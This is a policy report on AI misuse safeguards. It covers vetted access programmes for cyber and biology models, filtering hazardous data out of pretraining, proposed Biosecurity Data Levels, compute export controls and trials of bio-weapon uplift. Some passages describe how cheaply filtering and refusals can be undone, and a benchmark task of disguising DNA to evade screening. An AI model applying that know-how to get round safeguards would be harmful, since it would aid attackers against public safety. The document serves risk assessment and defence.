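| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Organisations for all three tiers, personal plans for one | Fewer interruptions from cyber safeguards |

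In biology, OpenAI asks applicants to describe their organisation and planned work, and it also requires organisational approval for the GPT-Rosalind API. Its *Rosalind Biodefense Program* covers work such as disease surveillance and the development of vaccines and treatments. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* that it wants frontier AI to give defenders a real advantage.

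OpenAI's cyber programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove that they are defenders, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported. By the middle of the year, it had three levels of access. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 to review and patch code. Approved defenders got the same model with safeguards better suited to jobs such as analysing malware. A separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for attacking systems that the user owned or had permission to test. Access to it could require a second approval, which no contract could guarantee, and approved organisations could not extend their access to customers.

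Starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic has three levels of cyber access instead of one. Organisations that use the API or an enterprise plan can apply for any level, while people on personal and team plans can apply only for Defense Access. Anyone can use the public models to find flaws in their own source code, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or tests of whether an attack works. An organisation chooses which parts of its account an approval covers, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*.

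OpenAI accepts individuals for cyber defence but organisations for biology. This is probably sensible, because freelancers and volunteers do a lot of security work, while someone working with pathogens needs a laboratory and therefore usually belongs to an institution.

Users may have to give up some privacy to get access. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from April 2026, excluded organisations whose agreements stop Anthropic from keeping their data. Without records, the company can't review misuse after it happens.

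Figures on uptake are scarce. In April, *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (OpenAI, 2026) named the first organisations in OpenAI's cyber programme, which ranged from open-source security teams to large enterprises. But OpenAI's overview of the programme doesn't give the number of applications, approvals or refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often OpenAI turns away honest people. One of the programme's criteria is whether an applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That favours a large security company over the only technician at a small hospital, who may need the help more.

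OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application page for companies and security professionals, that the checks won't prevent all misuse, and says it also relies on other safeguards.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Once someone has downloaded a model, vetting can't limit what they do with it, and they can often remove safeguards that the developer added after training. Developers can aim for more lasting protection by filtering hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and even open weights contain less of it.

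*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of this idea. The team, mainly from the non-profit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, some on the full text and others on a filtered version. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

The filter's first stage was a simple program that flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to hazardous biology. About 92% of the main training documents had fewer than two and passed. In the second stage, a small AI classifier could select which flagged documents to remove. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents. The two-stage filter needed less than 1% of the computation used in training, so its computing requirements are little reason to leave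 it out.

The team tested the filtered models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to hazardous knowledge but fairly harmless in itself. On the original test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects and common sense did not fall.

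The filtered models were also hard to teach the missing material later. The filtering remained effective through 10,000 steps of further training on about 305 million tokens of related text, more than ten times what safeguards added after the original training could withstand.

That is a large improvement on a poor baseline. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this much retraining would cost less than $100 in computing. Getting suitable data could be a bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the test questions and related documents they used cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble.

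Filtering can also fail without retraining. When the team gave a filtered model a relevant scientific abstract, the model could use it to answer questions about the subject that had been filtered out. A model connected to a search engine could therefore recover some of the filtered knowledge, though a person who can find the right paper may not need much help from the model. A second safeguard, which disrupts how the model processes harmful material, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences withstood every attack.

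Filtering training data is better suited to removing facts than to preventing behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with a crime from almost any text, whereas specialised scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents.

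Their experiment has limits too. The models were small and deliberately undertrained by current standards, and multiple-choice questions can't show whether someone could carry out an attack.

Maiwald and colleagues ran the test on protein language models, which learn patterns in protein sequences much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. They trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with model size. As the models got larger, the filtered ones improved at predicting the effects of viral mutations only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. For other proteins, the figure was 99%.

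For the largest model, most of that loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while performance on some other viral families barely changed. Further training on the missing proteins then restored nearly all the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be harder to undo in much bigger models. But most of the relevant protein data is public, so anyone trying to undo the filter could easily get it.

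Filtering also leaves the same gap in a model's knowledge for every user, hindering a vaccine group as well as an attacker, so it works well with vetted access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could host a filtered model and connect it to a database of dual-use knowledge only for trusted users. Maiwald and colleagues describe another method, in which training concentrates the sensitive knowledge in a small set of weights. The developer can remove those weights from the public version and keep them in the one for vetted users.

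### Biosecurity Data Levels

If retraining is cheap and suitable data is scarce, it makes sense to control the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed this idea in connection with a 2025 conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which don't correspond to the laboratory biosafety levels despite the similar name.

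| Level | Kind of data | Proposed restriction |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity and a physical security key |
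| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from families with human pandemic potential more dangerous than known natural forms | Screening in advance, inside the most closely monitored environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists send code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study medical records this way through OpenSAFELY. Shevlane wanted much the same arrangement for studying AI models.

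The restrictions would cover only new data. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, argues that trying to remove data that is already public would probably be futile and could harm public health work. She thinks new controls could still matter because scientists have yet to generate most of the data that future biological models will need. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because sharing it quickly can save lives.

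Under the proposal, an independent board would write rules that bind private laboratories as well as those with government grants. Scientists would get a decision by a fixed deadline and could appeal. This would address a real grievance, since committees that control access to human genetic data at the NIH can take months to decide, and applicants have little chance of overturning a refusal.

The scheme assumes that a model needs data about what a virus does, as well as its genetic sequence, to become dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that this could be wrong, because several models already predict how well viral variants will do from sequences alone. The protein experiments by Maiwald and colleagues are more encouraging. When they removed some virus families from the training data, the model did worse mainly on those families, so it had not made up the loss by learning from others.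 But a country that published the same data openly would still defeat the controls everywhere.

### How far practice falls short

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says that only 3% of 375 biological tools surveyed have any safeguards. Many of the rest probably need none, like the protein tool that NTI would rate at level 1, so the figure alone doesn't show how much danger there is.

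*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) summarises a survey that is more worrying because it looked at risk and access together. The survey found 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those with high potential for misuse, 61.5% were fully open. That is probably 8 out of 13 tools, so one or two different judgements would change the percentage a lot. The survey also found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easy it was to get. Under the NTI framework, the most dangerous tools would be the hardest to get.

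Access control matters more for these tools than for chatbots. A chatbot can refuse a request that reveals a bad purpose, but a protein model receives only a sequence or a structure, which doesn't show whether the user is a vaccine designer or an attacker. Users therefore have to be checked outside the model. Chan and colleagues call access control the most consequential safeguard because monitoring and withdrawal both require that the developer still control the model.

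Restricting access conflicts with scientific practice, because most journals and many funders require researchers to publish their data and tools, partly so that others can check the results. Microsoft and the biosecurity organisation IBBIS reached a compromise by setting up tiered access to sensitive material from a study in *Science*. Nobody could make roughly the same arrangement work for the H5N1 papers in 2012. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of its protein model AlphaFold 3 online and gives the weights to academic and other non-commercial users, although companies often have commercial motives for such choices too.

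The field also lacks a common standard. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another publishes a similar one with hardly any testing.

### Honest outsiders and dishonest insiders

Vetting will exclude some honest people. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that tests of legitimacy tend to favour rich, established institutions over new or poorer ones, particularly in the global South. Some people won't apply. One of their interviewees thought scientists might withhold their names for fear that their research interests would cost them funding or expose them to intimidation. Others might not trust a platform run by the US government.

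Flexible criteria, human reviewers and a right of appeal would help, though all of them add to the cost of vetting. Letting networks vouch for members they already know would help too. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform for sharing its biological AI tools widely. The harm also depends on how much a programme restricts. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to reach levels 3 and 4, so the virologist could use most biological software with little or no checking. The objection would be much stronger if developers started rating ordinary tools at level 3 as a precaution.

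Vetting reduces the number of people who could misuse the model, even if some dishonest people pass the checks. Suppose that one user in 100,000 wants to cause mass harm (an invented figure). Ten million unvetted users would include about 100 such people, while 10,000 vetted users would include 0.1 on average, even if the checks caught nobody. If attackers worked hard to get in and were fifty times as common among vetted users, the vetted group would include about five.

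But those five would have a more capable model, and probably better training and equipment than most of the 100. Similarly, Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a separate risk because they can get around verification and monitoring. A programme that vets its users therefore has to keep monitoring them after it admits them.

Bloomfield and colleagues list warning signs that a data provider could look for without reading anyone's research, such as a sudden surge in downloads, a login from an unexpected country, or a large download the week before someone leaves a job. A provider could also plant fake records that no honest project should need and see who opens them. These methods would produce false alarms, because nobody yet has good records of normal use. They are also better at catching thieves and hijacked accounts than at catching a trusted scientist with a bad purpose, which is what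 the FBI believed the anthrax sender was.

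## The case for spreading computing power to more countries

Vetted access helps only people whom a provider is willing and legally able to serve. Many governments want computing power that doesn't depend on a foreign company's approval, an aim they usually call "AI sovereignty". Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a workshop in June 2026, suggests that "AI agency" would be more accurate, since few people think a country could make everything from chips to chatbots by itself. Most governments want enough capacity of their own to have a choice.

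Fear of losing access grew after the United States blocked foreign users from Anthropic's models in June 2026. Washington acted because of what the models could do, but according to Stanford FSI, the reaction abroad focused mostly on an American "kill switch". Governments also worry that foreign firms will take their citizens' data and cheap labour and sell the results back to them.

Another complaint is that large firms neglect many languages. Models learn mostly from text in English and a few other languages, and they often handle the rest badly. Using a model in a neglected language can also cost more, because providers charge by the token. Petrov and colleagues found in 2023 that the same passage could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. A company with customers worldwide has little commercial reason to fix these problems for Amazigh, which is spoken in Morocco,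 so Morocco has arranged with the French company Mistral to develop models in Amazigh, Arabic and the Moroccan dialect Darija.

Diseases that mainly affect poor people are similarly neglected, because the patients can't pay much for drugs. H3D, a drug discovery centre in Cape Town, has used AI to choose which compounds to test against malaria and tuberculosis, but its software needs little computing power. For this sort of work, laboratory data and trained staff are probably scarcer than chips.

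### Who has the chips

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. The European Union has less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy. The report found no major AI cluster publicly known to be operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

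Cloud companies reach somewhat further. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count of 225 cloud regions, which are groups of large, linked data centres. Of these, 132 regions in 33 countries had AI chips, and only 24 of those countries had chips for training models. A count of cloud regions doesn't include private and university clusters, so a country missing from it may still have some capacity.

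A map of data centres can also mislead, because the company that runs a data centre may answer to another government. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies ran 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of total investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for about half the projects, so the true shares could be higher. Ownership of the chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

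Governments are responding mostly by building infrastructure such as data centres. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* finds that infrastructure accounts for 59% of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Governments announced more of these projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

### What a given amount of compute can do

Whether a national cluster gives a country independence depends on what the country wants to do with it. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that, a reasonable assumption, one chip can do about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

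The table compares three clusters. The first is an imaginary national research cluster of 1,000 H100s, whose chips alone would cost about $25 million. The second is JUPITER, a public supercomputer in Germany with about 24,000 chips roughly as fast as H100s. The third is OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate was running 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips by December 2025. Epoch AI counts each GB200 as about two and a half H100s.

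Companies rarely publish the size of their latest training runs, so the last row uses 100 days on the Abilene cluster as a stand-in. Frontier runs at the end of 2026 may well be larger.

| Job | Operations | 1,000 H100s | JUPITER | Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt a model with 70 billion weights, using 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²² | 29 hours | 1.2 hours | 7 minutes |
| Train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 years | 6 weeks | 4 days |
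| Train a frontier model | 8.6 × 10²⁶ | 68 years | 2.9 years | 100 days |

These times are best-case estimates. They leave out failed experiments, which use a lot of computing power, and assume that nobody else needs the machine. To finish one frontier run, JUPITER's operators would have to turn away all other users, including climate scientists, for nearly three years, and by then the model would be out of date.

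Running a finished model is much easier. If the 1,000 H100s worked at a tenth of their full speed, which is more typical when a model answers requests, they could produce about 10 million 1,000-token answers a day with Llama 3.1 405B. That would be enough for a busy public service in a medium-sized country.

A country can run and adapt models on a fairly modest cluster, but training frontier models takes one that is hundreds of times larger. Governments seem to know this. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (2026), Pablo Chavez, who helped compile CNAS's index of sovereign AI, counted 50 government-backed language models. Of the 40 whose builders disclosed their method, 23 were built at least partly on someone else's open-weight model. The most common was Meta's Llama, which Greece, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia all used. Chavez warns that Meta and Alibaba have both signalled a more closed approach.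 A country with plenty of chips could still lack good models to run on them.

### Public clusters, exported systems and shared benefits

The US National AI Research Resource, a public computing program for researchers, began as a pilot in January 2024. A government task force had asked for $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot has relied largely on computing time that federal agencies and companies contribute.

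The European Union had chosen 19 sites in 16 member states for its "AI factories" by October 2025. Each combines a supercomputer with advice for researchers and small companies. The EU also plans much larger "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, about as many as Abilene had at the end of 2025. It received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025, the month Abilene got its first chips. A year later, nobody had started building a gigafactory.

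India took a quicker route. Private companies own most of the chips in its programme, and the government pays part of the bill for approved users. By late 2025 the programme offered about 38,000 GPUs at an average of roughly 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour, less than a fifth of the $4 an hour in Anthropic's protein-design project. The chips vary in type and are spread across different data centres, so nobody could use all 38,000 for one training run, but students and start-ups don't need to.

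The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security and applications. The government can help finance selected packages. Scanlon and Chilukuri, in an article summarised by Boston Global Forum's *CNAS Insight* (2026), warn that many countries would rather define sovereignty for themselves than accept Washington's definition. They recommend including carefully evaluated open-weight models and working with credible local partners.

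Companies were selling such packages anyway. By June 2026, Nvidia had supported "AI factories", ready-made clusters often run by the national telephone company, in 25 countries, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). Sales to sovereign AI projects reportedly bring in about $30 billion, or 14% of Nvidia's revenue. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that offerings from the big American companies often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A government may stop relying on an American cloud company and start relying on an American chip company. Computer Weekly reports that the United Arab Emirates is now offering to rent computing power to countries that can't build their own. Countries that accept would depend on the Emirates too.

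**Benefit sharing** means giving countries a share of AI's gains even if they can pay little. A United Nations advisory body proposed a global fund for AI in 2024, and in February 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries. Half of that would buy 60,000 H100s at $25,000 each, or 600 for each of 100 countries. That is close to the imaginary cluster in the table, so the fund could substantially help countries run and adapt models. The largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so $3 billion is less than two days of their spending.

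Other researchers have proposed a "windfall clause", in which AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The clause is easier to sign because companies pay nothing until they make such profits, but a ministry in Malawi would have to wait until then for any benefit.

Stanford FSI discusses a bargain in which the United States guarantees another country access to frontier AI in return for safety and security commitments. This resembles the nuclear deals of the 1950s, in which the United States offered peaceful technology to countries that promised not to make weapons with it. Such promises can fail, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

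In AI, the guarantee might be the first part of the bargain to fail, because many governments don't currently trust Washington to keep one. The bargain also works best for countries with something to trade, such as Brazil with its energy or India with its data, while the poorest countries have the least leverage. Many governments care more about jobs than about catastrophic risks, so they may see the safety commitments as a concession to someone else's worries.

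### How suppliers can supervise computing

Cloud companies know who rents their chips, so they can check customers much as banks do. Richardson and colleagues describe how cloud companies could keep records, verify AI companies' reports of their computing use, and enforce rules. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to confirm the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyber attacks.

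Large training runs are hard to hide from the company that hosts them. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, made developers report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a run would take about 70 million H100-hours, costing $280 million at $4 an hour. A customer could split the work between several shell companies, but chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so scattering them across unconnected data centres makes training much slower.

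Supervising computing power helps against a rival building a frontier model, but it does little against one person misusing an existing one, because misuse can take much less computing. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the viral knowledge missing from their protein models for less than $80. No reporting threshold would distinguish a job that small from the ordinary work of thousands of students. Someone who runs an open-weight model to plan a cyber attack may likewise need only a few chips for a few days.

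Sellers can attach conditions to chips too. Since January 2026 the United States has considered sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, after previously expecting to refuse them. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include tests by an independent American laboratory, checks on customers, and safeguards on remote access. These conditions are hard to enforce once the chips have arrived. Some members of Congress want exported chips to report their location. A server in a known place would send the chip a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip has left Malaysia for somewhere distant, but not what the chip is doing.

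### From the diffusion rule to the rule on remote access

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted all countries into tiers for buying AI chips. Close allies could buy freely, while most other countries faced a national limit of roughly 50,000 H100s over several years, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. By the figures in the table, 50,000 H100s could train Llama 3.1 405B in about three weeks, so most countries could still have bought plenty of chips to run and adapt models. But many governments resented the ranking, and chip companies objected to losing sales. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

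The rule's end left an existing gap open. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule issued on 16 November 2026, took effect three days later and formally removed the diffusion rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it gets the chips. Data centres that already serve them have 90 days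 to get a licence. Online shops and social media companies can still rent chips for their recommendation systems.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. A company that rented slightly fewer would need almost four years to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the rule should make frontier training on rented chips very difficult if operators find out who their customers really are. The rule counts linked data centres together, which closes the most obvious loophole. But a company that only wants to run a finished model could rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected data centres.

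The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because American officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Companies based in the United States are exempt if the required reports are filed. So Microsoft can put chips in a Malaysian data centre without a licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one to get the same chips. This is an understandable precaution against smuggling, but it pushes these countries towards the dependence on American operators that they were trying to reduce.

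Malaysia and Singapore have little room to refuse the American chip rules. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister told operators to comply within two days of the announcement, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (2026) reported that Singapore's government defended the country as a trusted business hub and said it was discussing the details with American officials.

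### Whether rented computing is the safer gift

A rich country that wants to share AI could give away chips, model weights or time on a supervised cloud. Cloud time looks safest to the giver because it is the only one the giver can switch off later. It also suits many recipients, who don't have to find reliable electricity or engineers. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American export controls. Stanford FSI says that many national AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

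The power to cut off access protects the provider but also makes the recipient dependent. A provider that can cut off a bioweapons project can also cut off a health ministry during a trade dispute. Contracts help a little. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, though Meinhardt and colleagues take this as an admission that American law still applies. Microsoft also lets customers keep the encryption keys to their data somewhere else, which protects the data from being read but doesn't keep the service running.

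Owning chips doesn't make a country fully independent, because it still relies on a supplier, nearly always Nvidia, for upkeep and replacements. But a country that loses its chip supplier has a few years to find another before its machines become useless, while a cloud customer that loses access may have a few hours to find another provider.

How much safety the switch provides depends on how many chips are given. A university with 1,000 H100s of its own can't train a frontier model in any useful time. It could run a dangerous open-weight model, but so could anyone who rents eight GPUs. A small national cluster therefore adds little danger, and supervision from abroad would remove little of it. The main risk is probably that somebody resells the chips, and an inspector can check for that by counting them. An owner with 100,000 chips in one place could train a new and dangerous model, so the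 case for outside supervision is much stronger there. Such sites are also few enough to watch.

More owners would mean more people deciding who gets computing time, and their standards could vary as widely as those for BSL-4 laboratories. A donor could reasonably ask a national cluster to review projects and keep records, as most research clusters already do to some extent, without keeping the power to shut the cluster down.

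A country could rent most of its computing and own enough to keep essential services running on an open-weight model if a foreign provider cut it off. A single server with eight H100 GPUs might be enough for one hospital. The open-weight model would be weaker than the one it replaced, which probably wouldn't matter for translating clinic letters but might matter a great deal for finding flaws in power grid software.

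## How much AI adds to what an attacker can already do

Spreading chips and weights to more people adds danger only if the models help someone do harm they could not have done anyway. Researchers measure that help in four main ways: asking a model questions, giving it tasks to complete with software tools, comparing attack plans that people write with and without AI, and watching people with and without AI try to do the practical work. The later methods in this list more closely resemble a real attack but cost far more, so there are many test scores and very few laboratory trials.

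### Question tests

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical virology laboratory problems. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

Open-weight models have since outscored experts on biology tests too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model, Beam, compares 13 open-weight models. On a test about human pathogens, the models scored between 48% and 61%, while the median expert scored below 31%. On the text-only virology questions, Beam scored 52% and experts scored 21%.

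The experts were at some disadvantage because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not ask a colleague, which most scientists would do first (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). But the gap is too wide for these limits to explain all of it.

A high score on a question test shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner would know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. These tests are probably most useful for ruling out danger, since a model that does badly on them is unlikely to help anyone much, though few capable models do badly on them now.

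### Agent tasks

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models as agents, meaning that they could run programs, search the web and check their own work. The three jobs were designing pieces of DNA that fit together, disguising a DNA sequence so that screening software misses it, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Biologists with a doctorate or similar experience spent 175 hours on the same jobs, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%. Every model beat the median expert on all three jobs. In a separate check, a robot following one model's instructions assembled DNA correctly in all three attempts, although a human assistant supplied photographs and error messages.

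Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task, and some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. The models did worst at disguising DNA, where they had no published method to follow.

Results from other agent tests are weaker. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that many models scored near 80% when asked which biological design tool performs a given function. They did worse when they had to infer the right tool from a realistic scenario, and they ran the tools unreliably. *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models had improved at answering biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish.

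Agent tests also show how often a model refuses. Three of the closed models that Liu and colleagues tested refused every attempt at the disguise task. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 rarely refused anything. In Reflection AI's comparison, Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, but ten of the other twelve open-weight models refused 36% or fewer. Two models with the same knowledge can therefore give an attacker very different amounts of help, at least until someone trains the refusals away.

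### Trials with and without AI

Trials that compare people with and without AI measure uplift directly. Anthropic's 2025 trial of plans for acquiring a biological weapon is an early example. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trial for Amazon with far more people. Zhang and colleagues gave people biology problems they could solve at a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners in a real laboratory.

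| Trial | Task | Participants | Result with AI, compared with internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Written plan | Very few | 2.53 times the score with Claude Opus 4, 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 | Large, because the groups were small |
| Gupta and colleagues | Written plan | 139 in biology | No material uplift in biology | A modest effect could fall below the threshold |
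| Zhang and colleagues | Computer problems | 57 | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 times |
| Hong and colleagues | Laboratory work | 153 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI; pooled estimate 1.42 times the success on a typical task | 0.74 to 2.62 times for the pooled estimate |

The Anthropic figures come from Gupta and colleagues' summary of earlier work. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. With so few people, one or two unusually good plans can change the ratio a lot. Also, a plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not 2.53 times as likely to work. Chan and colleagues cite two older planning trials, an OpenAI trial with 100 people and a RAND exercise. Neither found a significant effect, but both used models from around 2023.

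The biology participants in Amazon's trial had taken at least one college course in a subject such as microbiology or genetics. They played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. To count as material, the uplift had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people starting from nothing and for people improving an existing plan. The uplift was not material for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It was for radiological weapons, so Amazon added safeguards and retested the model, which was then below the threshold.

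A model could give some real help without meeting that demanding standard. The experts judged that 19% of the AI-assisted biology plans contained expert-level instruction. But their lowest average estimate of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%, so good instruction was not enough for a convincing attack.

In Reflection AI's November 2026 trial, the most recent, 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

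Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial can't establish this because it had no group without AI, but it gives weak evidence that Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 offers. The median score of zero is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attack needs only one person to succeed. The participant who scored 56 therefore matters more than the 17 who made no progress.

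In the computer trial, beginners with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. However, *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that beginners' accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17% with AI. They therefore still got most answers wrong. The increase is 3.4-fold, or 3.9-fold in odds, so the headline figure of 4.16 probably reflects rounding or a statistical adjustment.

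The AI models alone often did better than the people using them. Some of the shortfall therefore came from how people used the models, and it could shrink as people learn to use them better or as models need less guidance.

### The laboratory trial

Hong and colleagues ran their trial at the research organisation Active Site in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with a virus that does not cause disease. Their only instruction was safety training and a general course on using AI. The AI group could use leading models from three companies with the safety classifiers turned off.

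Only four people with AI and five without finished the three core tasks. Forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the other group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it would probably have missed a fairly important effect.

The partial results lean towards the AI group. In that group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as some evidence against a large effect, with signs of modest help. That seems fair for the models and users tested. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it.

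A later analysis makes the result less comforting. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examines how much of the failure came from a lack of practical skill and how much from bad advice. It looks at one step that people could do entirely at a computer. The original trial counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials for this step, but laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count.

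The 29 were probably more careful than the rest, so their success rate may not apply to everyone. But the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

### Why the results conflict

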